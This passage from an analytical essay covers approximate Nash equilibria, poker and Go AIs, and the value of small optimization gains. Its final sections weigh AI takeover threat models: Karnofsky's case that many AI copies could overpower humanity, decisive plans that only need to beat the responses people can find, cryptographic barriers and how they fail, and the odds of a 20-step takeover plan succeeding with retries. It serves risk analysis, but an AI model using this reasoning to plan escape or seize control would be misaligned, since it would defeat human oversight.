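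2. The sample works like an opinion poll. If *k* is large enough, each of Ann's actions earns about as much against Bob's sample as against his original strategy, and the same is true for Bob's actions against Ann's sample.
3. Suppose all these averages are within ε/2 of the originals. Every action in Ann's sample was a best reply to Bob's original strategy, so it now earns at most ε/2 less than before. Any other action earns at most ε/2 more than the original best reply did. Ann can therefore gain at most ε by switching, and so can Bob.

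If each player has *N* actions, the probability that any of the averages is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4*N* · e^(−*k*ε²/2), by a standard bound on sampling errors. This is below 1 once *k* exceeds 2 ln(4*N*)/ε², so at least one pair of samples of that size must work. A computer can find such a pair without knowing the equilibrium by checking every possible pair of samples. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, gives the running time as *N*^O((log *N*)/ε²).

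With 100 actions and an ε of 0.1, the formula requires about 1,200 draws, twelve times the number of actions. The sample can then include every action several times, so the theorem doesn't narrow the search at all. Each player has more than 10¹⁵⁰ possible samples. With a million actions, about 3,040 draws are enough, so there is an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses at most 0.3% of the actions. Trying every sample would still be infeasible.

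These are worst-case figures. For an ordinary game with 100 actions per player, standard software usually finds an exact equilibrium quickly.

### Is quasipolynomial time necessary?

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that the sampling method's running time is close to the best possible for some fixed ε, assuming a hypothesis called *ETH for PPAD*. Under this hypothesis, End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time, and no algorithm can find the approximate equilibrium in much less than *N*^(log *N*) steps. The result holds only when ε is sufficiently small, and the proof gives no useful figure for how small. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for ε between that unknown value and 0.3095.

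The refutation of the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) doesn't overturn this bound. A computer can translate End-of-Line into a satisfiability formula of similar length, so the new 3-SAT algorithms also solve End-of-Line slightly faster than exhaustive search. But Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that ETH for PPAD allows savings that small. ETH for PPAD may still be true, though people have less reason to trust it now that ordinary ETH has been refuted.

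Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured a PCP theorem for PPAD in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015). It concerns games with many players, each of whom has few actions and is affected by few others. They conjectured that finding strategies for these games is PPAD-hard even if a small fixed share of the players may do badly and the rest only have to be within a fixed ε of their best reply. OpenAI proved the conjecture in 2026 with a translation that makes instances only slightly longer. A translation that squared the length would weaken a lower bound on running time from 2^*n* to 2^√*m* for a game of size *m*.

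Rubinstein had already obtained the two-player bound without this theorem, so its main effect is on other results:

- Golowich shows that the sampling method is nearly optimal even as ε shrinks, so halving ε really does require about four times as large an exponent. His proof relied on both the conjecture and ETH for PPAD, and now needs only the latter.
- Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, study markets in which every buyer must get almost the best bundle they can afford. They show that finding suitable prices is PPAD-hard for some fixed error if the conjecture is true, and that any proof of such hardness for a broad class of these markets would also prove the conjecture. OpenAI's theorem makes their hardness result unconditional.
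- *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) derives a similar result for a method of allocating items, such as school places, with artificial money.

### Learning from regret

Two-player poker is zero-sum, but a table of all its strategies would be far too large for a linear program. Poker programs instead learn by playing against themselves and tracking *regret*, which is how much more an action would have earned than the program did.

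Suppose Ann plays rock in the ordinary $1 game and loses $1 to Bob's paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won $1, so her regrets are $1 for paper and $2 for scissors. If she follows a rule called *regret matching*, she chooses each action with probability proportional to its total positive regret, so she next plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If she keeps doing this, her average regret per round shrinks toward zero. It is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds halves this bound.

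In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret means low exploitability. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be Ann's average earnings when she uses strategy *x* and Bob uses *y*. Let *x̄* and *ȳ* be their average strategies over all the rounds, and let *ū* be what Ann actually earned per round. Then

Ann's average regret = max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *ȳ*) − *ū*,

Bob's average regret = *ū* − min over *y* of *u*(*x̄*, *y*).

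Adding these cancels *ū* and leaves what a perfect opponent would earn against Bob's average strategy, minus what Ann's average strategy would earn against a perfect opponent. This difference equals the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. If each player's average regret is below 1 cent, neither average strategy can lose more than 2 cents a round relative to equilibrium play. The guarantee applies only to the average strategies, because the strategies in individual rounds may keep cycling.

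*Counterfactual regret minimization*, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, applies this to games with many steps. It runs regret matching separately in every situation a player can distinguish, such as holding two kings after the opponent raises. It weights each possible outcome by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to it if the player were trying to reach that situation. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets across these situations, so reducing each one separately is enough.

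### Poker

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It used a faster version of counterfactual regret minimization on 4,800 processors for 68 days. The game has about 14 trillion distinct situations, few enough for the team to compute a perfect opponent's winnings. They came to just under 0.001 big blinds per hand. (A big blind is a standard opening bet.)

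The team considered this good enough to call the game essentially solved. Playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years comes to about 61 million hands. Even over that many hands, luck typically shifts the average result per hand by about 0.0006 big blinds, so a perfect opponent couldn't be 95% sure of being ahead after a lifetime of play.

Without fixed bet sizes, the game has around 10¹⁶¹ situations, so nobody can compute a perfect reply. In 2016 Viliam Lisý and Bowling showed how to find a lower bound on exploitability using an opponent that looks only a short way ahead. Several of the best programs from the annual computer poker competition lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to it, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75.

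In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals in this version of poker. It won by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. Libratus started from a strategy for a simplified game and computed more precise ones during play. Overnight, it calculated responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most effectively, so that they couldn't keep exploiting the same gaps. The four professionals couldn't find a lasting weakness in 20 days, but the match doesn't put an upper limit on what a perfect opponent could win.

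### Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program that defeated the most decorated human player by a large margin. This was the first superhuman result in Stratego, and it took far less computing than earlier attempts. Ataraxos learned by playing against itself and searched ahead during games. A program built the same way beat three multiple-time world champions at Barrage, a shorter version of the game.

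In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a strategy game in which players expand territory on a partly hidden map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Over two months on the public ladder, it finished first in every weekly ranking.

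These results measure how well the programs do against people who have had limited time to study them. In games this large, the usual test of exploitability is to train an attacker, a second program meant to beat the one being tested. If the attacker wins, it has found a weakness, but a loss doesn't rule one out, because a better attacker might still succeed.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

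Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers by having them play against a fixed copy of KataGo, a free Go program that is much stronger than any human. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it ran at superhuman settings.

The attackers won by exploiting a mistake KataGo makes, rather than by playing Go well. In the best-known attack, KataGo surrounds a group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own, and the attacker then gradually encloses the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses many stones at once. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never trained against. People can learn it too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, used it without a computer's help to beat a top program in 14 of 15 games.

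The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs easily beat the attackers, and the attackers beat KataGo. A single strength rating can't describe such a cycle. Go is a zero-sum game for two players with no chance or hidden information, so an unbeatable strategy exists in principle. KataGo's play was far from that strategy in these positions, even though it outplayed every human in normal games.

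In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it over many rounds against new attackers, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some defenses stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which mostly found new forms of the same ring attack. A newer program may have since fixed this weakness, but to show that, it would have to withstand new attackers trained specifically against it, not just beat people or old attackers.

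A program can therefore beat every human and still be highly exploitable. Self-play mostly produces the kinds of positions good players reach, so the program gets little practice in strange ones. An attacker can steer the game into those strange positions.

But exploitability measures what a perfect opponent could win, and a real opponent first has to learn how to exploit the strategy. The attackers could practice against a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, which real opponents often can't do. Someone who faces an unfamiliar strategy only once, or whose opponent keeps changing its strategy, may never find the weakness.

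### Three or more players

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each secretly choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the others', that player pays the other two $1 each. Otherwise nobody pays. If everyone tosses a coin, they all break even on average, and no one can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if Bob and Cara both always choose heads while Ann keeps tossing her coin, she differs from them half the time and loses an average of $1 a round. Her equilibrium strategy protects her if one of the other players departs from theirs, but not if both do.

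No strategy could guarantee Ann a smaller loss, because Bob and Cara can secretly toss one coin and both follow the result. Ann then differs from them half the time whatever she does.

She can also lose when everyone plays an equilibrium strategy. "Everyone chooses heads" and "everyone chooses tails" are both equilibria, since anyone who switched alone would pay $2. If Ann follows one while Bob and Cara follow the other, she loses $2 every round. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any combination of the players' equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium. A conflict among several states, companies and AI systems has more than two players, so even an exact equilibrium strategy wouldn't protect one of them against an alliance of the others.

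Equilibria also become harder to compute. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove that finding one is PPAD-complete even when the players form two opposing teams, if teammates share a goal but can't perfectly coordinate their actions. For *k* players with arbitrary interests, a simple polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an ε of 1 − 1/*k*. With ten players, that is 0.9, so a player might still gain 90% of the payoff range by switching strategies. Better algorithms exist, but their guarantees also approach 1 as the number of players grows. Deng and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid this if ETH for PPAD is true, because for every fixed ε below 1, some number of players makes the problem too hard.

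With three or more players, minimizing regret still helps a player do almost as well as the best fixed strategy would have done against the others' actual play, but the players' average strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm used a form of counterfactual regret minimization anyway for Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. In 2019 it won about 0.05 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one server and would have cost about $150 at cloud prices. The professionals weren't allowed to cooperate against it, so the match didn't test how Pluribus would do against a coalition.

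## What is a small gain in optimization worth?

The poker program Pluribus won only about 0.05 big blinds per hand, but over 10,000 hands that came to about 500 big blinds. A planner who cuts costs by 1% may likewise gain much more than 1%, or nothing, depending on what happens to the saving afterward.

### Thin margins

Suppose a delivery company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $96 million, so its profit is $4 million. Cutting costs by 2% saves $1.92 million and raises profit by 48%, to $5.92 million. The company's costs are 24 times its profit, so each 1% cut in costs raises profit by 24%. If its costs were $80 million, the same 2% cut would raise profit by only 8%.

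*Complexity no Bar to AI* argues on these grounds that a shipping company that eliminated the last 1% or 2% of inefficiency from its plans would have a major advantage over its rivals. But better planning rarely affects all of a company's costs. If driving makes up a quarter of the $96 million, routes that are 2% cheaper save $480,000 and raise profit by 12%.

### Delivery routes at UPS

The best-documented case is ORION, the software that plans routes for UPS's 55,000 American drivers. Before ORION, drivers followed a standard order of streets and adapted it to the day's packages using their own judgment. ORION keeps roughly to that order but changes it where doing so saves money, using a heuristic that combines versions of Lin and Kernighan's method with simulated annealing and other techniques.

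Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) report in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* that ORION cost $295 million to develop and introduce. It had saved $320 million by December 2015, and they expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver used it. All five worked for UPS. A unit that reports to the company's finance chief and had no stake in the project checked the savings. That makes the figure more reliable than an unchecked claim, but it isn't an outside audit.

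The expected saving of $300 million to $400 million a year is 0.5% to 0.7% of UPS's 2015 revenue of $58 billion and 6% to 8% of that year's net profit of $4.8 billion, though taxes would take part of it. FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* reports that ORION shortens a typical route by 6 to 8 miles a day and that one mile per driver per day is worth $50 million a year to UPS. Multiplying these figures gives the same range.

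These savings come from replacing drivers' judgment with a good heuristic, so they don't measure the value of replacing the heuristic with an exact solver. UPS had reason not to try an exact solver. Drivers leave as soon as their vans are loaded, and UPS estimates that one wasted minute per driver per day costs $15 million a year. A solver that kept every driver waiting ten minutes a day would therefore cost $150 million a year, up to half of what ORION saves.

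ORION's first version failed because it solved the wrong problem. Its routes looked cheaper, but they changed from day to day and didn't follow the order of packages in the van, so drivers lost time searching for packages. It also scheduled some deliveries to businesses late in the day, when drivers were due there to collect parcels. The maps often had the wrong customer locations and travel times. UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or give up.

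Improving the data and training people then took more work than developing the algorithm. UPS bought a commercial map, corrected it with GPS positions recorded by its vans, and assigned 700 people to introduce the system. Preparing each route took six working days on average. The initial estimate was 17, which had made the project hard to justify. Holland and colleagues admit that ORION still misses things that a person would easily notice and that some drivers can beat it.

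### Power plants and television stations

Each day, the operator of an electricity grid decides which power plants to start for the next day. Starting a plant is expensive, so the operator can't just use the cheapest power in each hour. For years operators solved this problem by *Lagrangian relaxation*. They dropped the requirement that total output match demand, set a price for power in each hour instead, and let the software schedule each plant separately. They then adjusted the prices and repaired the schedule until supply met demand. In the 2000s many switched to integer programming, which schedules all the plants together.

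In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren compared the two methods on a simplified model of New England's grid with 276 generating units. The cheapest schedule for one day cost $8.07 million. Eleven schedules from the older method cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more, or about $43,000 to $147,000. If every day were the same, the extra cost would be $16 million to $53 million a year. They used a textbook version of the older method without fine-tuning, so the savings over commercial software may have been smaller.

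PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, estimated that the switch saved it $90 million a year. That is about 0.3% of the roughly $35 billion it billed in 2010.

A larger figure often quoted for grid optimization comes from MISO, the grid operator for much of the American Midwest. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, gave MISO its Franz Edelman Award and reported regional savings of $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion from 2007 through 2010, based on MISO's own annual study. RTO Insider's *MISO Touts $3.5B in 2020 Savings for Members* (2021) explains that MISO's later figure compares membership with each utility operating alone. Most of that benefit could come from sharing power plants, even with a mediocre solver, so these figures don't isolate the value of better optimization.

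Small differences in total cost can also decide who makes money. In each of the eleven New England schedules, between 109 and 141 of the 276 units earned a different amount than under the cheapest schedule. Some units that lost money under the cheapest schedule made money under the others. Getting closer to the optimum didn't reliably reduce these differences, and Sioshansi and colleagues found that they could be large even when a schedule was a tiny fraction of a percent from optimal. The last half percent may therefore matter little to the people paying for electricity but be worth a great deal to the owner of one plant.

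In the US spectrum incentive auction of 2016 and 2017, a solver's speed affected prices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted to buy airwaves from television stations, move the remaining stations into fewer channels and sell the freed airwaves to mobile phone companies. It offered each station a high price to stop broadcasting and lowered the offer round by round. Before each reduction, the solver checked whether the station could still fit into the remaining channels without interference if it rejected the lower offer. This is an NP-hard problem similar to map coloring. If the station couldn't fit, or the solver didn't find an answer in time, the station's price stopped falling. When the solver missed a solution that existed, the government could end up paying more than necessary.

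By the FCC's figures, phone companies and other buyers bid $19.8 billion, and 175 stations received about $10 billion. Those amounts measure the value of the whole exchange, only part of which depended on the software. But a weaker solver that raised the payments to stations by 1% would have cost about $100 million.

### Recent award finalists

INFORMS (2026) lists the FCC and UPS among past winners of the Edelman Award, and says finalists' projects have produced more than $431 billion in documented value since 1972. The table gives results for some finalists from 2025 and 2026. The organizations supplied their own figures. Lustig, Pekgün and Chari (2026) summarize the 2025 figures in *Introduction*, and INFORMS summarizes those for 2026.

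| Finalist | Baseline | What changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WM, waste collection (2025) | Routes planned by hand | Heuristic routing of industrial trucks | 1.24% more efficient, $11 million a year |
| Lufthansa (2025) | Controllers' decisions | Software for rescheduling after disruptions at Swiss | €12 million a year |
| SF Express, parcels (2025) | Mostly manual planning | Heuristics for air and road networks | Over $1 billion since 2018 |
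| Amazon (2025) | One national network | Eight largely self-sufficient US regions | $0.45 per item |
| ECCO, shoes (2026) | Manual orders | Integer program for restocking 536 stores | 1.09% of key operating costs |
| India's food department (2026) | Earlier transport plans | Optimized food transport in each state | 2.5 billion rupees a year |
| Microsoft (2026) | Fragmented manual planning | Optimized shipments for its cloud business | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year |

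Lustig and colleagues explain that volunteer experts check the semifinalists' claims by talking to the team, the users and the managers. These checks make outright fabrication unlikely, but they can't always separate the effect of the software from everything else that changed. WM's figure, for example, compares one year with the year before. WM also reports that the new routes helped raise the division's operating margin by 1.57 percentage points. If the 1.24% was a cut in costs, it added at most about 1.24 points to the margin, so at least a fifth of the rise had other causes.

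The competition also selects successful projects, so they are weak evidence of what a typical company would gain. In most of them, the baseline was planning by hand. Microsoft, the 2026 winner (INFORMS, *2026 Edelman Gala Celebrates Excellence*, 2026), says its system more than halved the time needed to fulfill orders. That is a useful gain in speed, but it may have come without any reduction in the optimality gap.

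A small gain can be worth the most when only the winner is rewarded. USA Cycling, winner of the 2025 Franz Edelman Award, used integer programming and race simulations to choose its riders for the women's team pursuit, their order and when they should change places. The team had come sixth at the 2023 world championships. At the 2024 Olympics it finished in 4:04.306, eight seconds faster than the year before, and beat New Zealand by about 0.6 seconds. If it had improved by only seven seconds, it would have lost the final. Some of the eight seconds surely came from training and fitness, but any one of several small improvements could have decided the gold medal.

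### When rivals copy the improvement

The delivery company's profit in the example rises by 48% only if prices stay the same. Suppose its rivals adopt the same software, and competition pushes prices down until revenue from the same deliveries has fallen by $1.92 million. Profit then returns to $4 million, and customers receive the whole saving. If a company didn't adopt the software, its profit would fall to $2.08 million. The improvement may therefore be essential to each company without giving any of them a lasting advantage.

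UPS has patented much of ORION and keeps the algorithm's details secret, but competitors can still develop their own route-planning systems. FedEx already had one, ROADS, according to Market Realist's *ORION* (2016). UPS could still benefit if its system was better or arrived earlier, but some of the gain went to drivers and customers. Holland and colleagues say that ORION helps UPS keep its drivers among the highest paid in the industry and lets customers choose delivery times for a small fee.

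### The optimizer's curse

Many of these gains are estimates, and choosing the plan that looks best tends to favor one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if each estimate is right on average.

Suppose a company is comparing ten plans, each of which would actually save $10 million a year. Its estimates of the savings have random errors with a standard deviation of $2 million, and it picks the plan with the highest estimate. On average, the highest of ten such estimates is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the company expects to save about $13.1 million a year. It will save $10 million, the same as if it had picked a plan at random.

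Comparing more plans makes the disappointment worse. With three equally good plans, it averages 0.85 standard deviations, or $1.7 million here. Similarly, a solver that searches millions of routes will tend to choose roads whose travel times the map underestimates.

The chosen plan has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the plan that is truly best. The best plan's estimate equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the chosen plan's true value. So on average, the chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as its own true value.

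The curse is weaker if the plans differ in true value. If the true values of three plans are one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. (The original paper printed 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) If the values are two standard deviations apart, it picks the best plan 92% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.21. Errors that all the estimates share also do less harm. If a company overestimates the amount of oil in a field, every plan for developing the field looks too good, but the error doesn't favor any one plan.

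Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what one would have expected before the analysis. Suppose the true savings of such plans usually average $10 million, with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, the best guess for a plan with estimate *v* is

10 + (*v* − 10) · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Suppose τ is $1 million. A hastily analyzed plan is estimated at $13 million with σ = $2 million, so only a fifth of its apparent advantage is likely to be real, and the best guess is $10.6 million. A carefully tested plan is estimated at $11 million with σ = $0.5 million, so the best guess is $10.8 million. The company should choose the tested plan, although its estimate is $2 million lower.

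Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, asks where the company is supposed to get these probabilities. One answer is to learn them from the estimates. If the estimates for many plans vary more than their errors would explain, the excess shows how much the plans really differ. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that this kind of method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, appears in both Smith and Winkler’s paper and a similar article from the following year.

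Ben-Haim suggests a form of satisficing. The company sets the lowest saving it can accept, then chooses the plan that can absorb the largest error and still reach it, with each plan's error measured in units of its own typical error. If the company needs $9 million, the tested plan can absorb an error of (11 − 9)/0.5 = 4 units and the hasty plan only (13 − 9)/2 = 2. If it needs $12 million, the tested plan falls short even if its estimate is exactly right, so only the hasty plan has a chance. So how much weight to give an uncertain improvement depends on how much the planner needs.

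Searching for better plans can still help, because a plan with a higher estimate is usually better if all the estimates are equally reliable. But when the errors in those estimates are large compared with the real differences between plans, a plan that scores 1% higher in the model may be only 0.2% better in practice, and more accurate data may help more than a better solver.

### Small edges over many rounds

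*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a chess example of how an advantage can grow through repetition. The best chess program of 2016, Komodo, had a rating of 3358, while the world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. Under the standard rating formula, Komodo's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−(3358 − 2882)/400)) ≈ 0.94,

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If we ignore draws and treat this as a 94% chance of winning each game, Komodo has about a 99.8% chance of winning a best-of-five match. It would lose one match in 500 instead of about one game in 16.

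But a 94% chance is already a huge advantage. A player who wins 51% of rounds needs far more repetition.

| Match length | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 51% |
| Best of 5 | 52% |
| Best of 101 | 58% |
| Best of 1,001 | 74% |
| Best of 10,001 | 98% |

A player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of luck grows only with its square root. A player with half the edge therefore needs about four times as many rounds to be equally confident of coming out ahead. This makes a small edge more dependable for a company, which may plan 10,000 deliveries in a morning, than for a country, which fights far fewer wars.

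The calculation also assumes that the rounds are independent. Suppose Komodo's 6% chance of losing were entirely the chance that its opponent had found a trick that always works. Komodo would then win 94% of matches of any length, because an opponent with the trick would win every round. The attacks on KataGo show that a strong program can have such a weakness. A mistake that a stronger player makes every time is therefore a greater danger to it than occasional bad luck.

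Winning most rounds makes later rounds easier only if the winnings carry over. An investor with $1 million who earns 6% a year instead of 5% gets an extra $300,000 over 30 years if she spends the returns each year. If she reinvests them, she gets about $1.42 million extra, because each year's gain earns more in the years that follow.

### Gains that stay small

Most of ORION's savings don't compound. A shorter route on Monday doesn't make Tuesday's route any shorter, so a 1% saving every day is still a 1% saving at the end of the year. UPS can invest the money it saves, but it could do the same with money from any other source.

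Part of the benefit did carry over. Centers that used ORION kept improving after the first year because planners learned from its routes. The planners could predict more accurately how long each driver would need, so they assigned packages to vans better and revised the standard order of streets. Computing capacity freed by better software, such as the 0.7% that AlphaEvolve recovered in Google's data centers, can also be used to find the next improvement.

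Even then, the gains have to keep coming. If each round improves a system's performance by 1%, performance doubles after about 70 rounds. If each gain is 5% smaller than the last, because the easiest improvements come first, the total gain never exceeds about 22%. A small gain is therefore likely to stay small when rivals can copy it, when it affects only a small part of the costs, or when there is little left to improve. It can grow large when it decides a close contest, or when each gain helps produce the next and much can still be improved.

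## Does a decisive advantage need a near-optimal plan?

A gain of 1% can decide a close contest, but it makes no difference when one side is far ahead. The limits on optimization therefore protect humanity from a hostile AI system only if the system would have to get near those limits to win. People who expect computational hardness to keep AI in check usually assume that the system would have to do so.

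### The argument for a ceiling

*Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs their argument as a chain of premises.

1. Most of the problems an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Anyone can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
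5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

The first two premises are about worst cases and exact solutions, so they are already challenged by a travelling salesman tour of 81,998 bars that has been proven shortest. The last two premises fail where margins are thin or gains compound.

The technologist Ramez Naam applied the argument to an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice as much design work, which is enough to design a mind about 1.41 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. This new mind would be only about 70% as intelligent as the AI, so Naam expects no runaway growth.

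Gwern Branwen replies that the AI could get a successor 100% as intelligent as itself by copying its own files. Naam's calculation also holds the amount of computing fixed. If each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much computing, progress slows but continues as long as the AI can get more computers. Growth that eventually stops can still be dangerous if it ends well above the human level.

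Gwern compares brains to show that diminishing returns can still have large consequences. A cat has about 760 million neurons, 11 times as many as a mouse, but is not 11 times as clever. People have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet people went to the Moon and drove many other species extinct. This is a good reason not to infer small consequences from diminishing returns, though it doesn't show how far AI will get.

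A proof that no method solves every instance of a problem gives people no advantage over computers on the instances that someone can solve. This weakens an argument by Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer. He argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, so people who can push that boundary forward will never run out of work. Chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense, but programs have long beaten everyone at both. AI systems have also solved open problems in mathematics. For example, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about unit distances in May 2026.

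### Barriers made of hard problems

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams (2026) proposes building obstacles around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do when they design ciphers. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, thinks fears of AI takeover are too hard to falsify to justify extreme measures such as halting research. He argues that computer scientists can prove theorems about hardness, though not about "intelligence", and that these theorems apply to every program, however clever. Even without such obstacles, he expects naturally occurring hard problems to limit AI systems, just as they limit people.

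Natural hard problems do not reliably constrain a planner, because their hardness is an obstacle only when a nearly optimal solution is worthless. Two of the three examples Adams gives are the traveling salesman problem and knapsack, and planners routinely find solutions to both within a tiny fraction of a percent of the optimum.

Computational hardness also hinders both sides. If nobody can find the best way to allocate a country's defenses, the defenders can't either. In cryptography, hardness favors one side because that side holds a secret key, but natural problems don't come with a key.

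The deliberate version is more promising. Engineers could build a machine that acts only on instructions with a valid digital signature, and an AI without the key would have to solve a hard problem to forge one. This wouldn't protect against a person who signs something they shouldn't, or against a flaw in the software that checks the signature. Adams concedes that he has no general way to turn AI safety into cryptography.

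The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without relying on theorems. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at these tasks, which experiments can test.

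### What a plan has to beat

The theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, doesn't think P ≠ NP would protect humanity from robots. To defeat us, they would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

lazygraduatestudent, the complexity theorist who defended encryption against Gwern, agrees with him here. There is almost certainly no good algorithm for working out who wins a game of Go from a randomly chosen position, and turning the whole galaxy into a computer might not be enough to do it. But an AI can beat people at Go without one, because people can't solve the game either.

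This distinction can be made precise. Let *v*(*x*, *y*) be how much control an AI ends up with if it follows plan *x* and people respond with *y*, and let *t* be the amount that counts as decisive. Let *R* be the set of responses that people can actually find and carry out in time. The plan is certain to work if

*v*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *t* for every *y* in *R*.

This condition does not require *x* to be the best plan. The optimum matters in only two cases. If the best plan falls short of *t* against some response in *R*, no planner can be sure of winning, however intelligent. If the best plan barely reaches *t*, only a near-optimal planner can be sure of winning. Otherwise, many plans are good enough, and the AI needs to find only one of them.

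The size of *R* matters as much as the AI's skill. A superhuman strategy can have a serious weakness, as KataGo's did, but the weakness helps the defenders only if they find it before the plan is complete. More warning, better tools and more practice make *R* larger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would lose to a superintelligence even though nobody can say exactly how. An amateur can likewise be sure of losing to a strong chess program without predicting its moves. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who demands a detailed story first, but chess players start with equal pieces. A grandmaster would beat even a perfect player who started without a queen and both rooks, because no plan is good enough from that position. People now control nearly all the world's weapons, factories and power stations. Whether chess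 is the right comparison depends on how large that head start is and how much of it people hand over to AI.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity without planning better than people do. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer and that they work together against humanity.

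Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates of both amounts, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

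This argument doesn't assume an optimal plan, so no theorem about hardness weakens it. Its weak point is the assumption that the AI systems cooperate with one another. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI systems, which would keep one another in check. He answers that a balance of power doesn't help if the AI systems share goals that people don't have. That is correct, but if a large share of the systems stayed loyal to their users, they would be on the human side, and the others could lose their advantage in numbers.

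Copies of a model also tend to fail in the same way. KataGo lost to the same attack game after game, and a hundred million copies of one model could all have the same weakness.

### Twenty steps

A plan for taking over the world would presumably have many steps, and a planner that is good enough at each one may still fail somewhere. If a plan has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

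If the agent can retry each failed step once, and the attempts are independent, a step fails only when both attempts do. With a 5% failure rate per attempt, that happens 0.25% of the time, so the 20-step plan succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%. To reach 95% without retries, the agent would have to cut its failure rate per step by a factor of about 20, from 5% to about 0.26%.

| Success per attempt | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
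|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 80% | 1% | 44% | 85% |

The independence assumption is optimistic. Suppose half of the 5% failure rate comes from steps the agent can't do, so retrying never helps. Then the plan succeeds about 60% of the time, even with unlimited retries.

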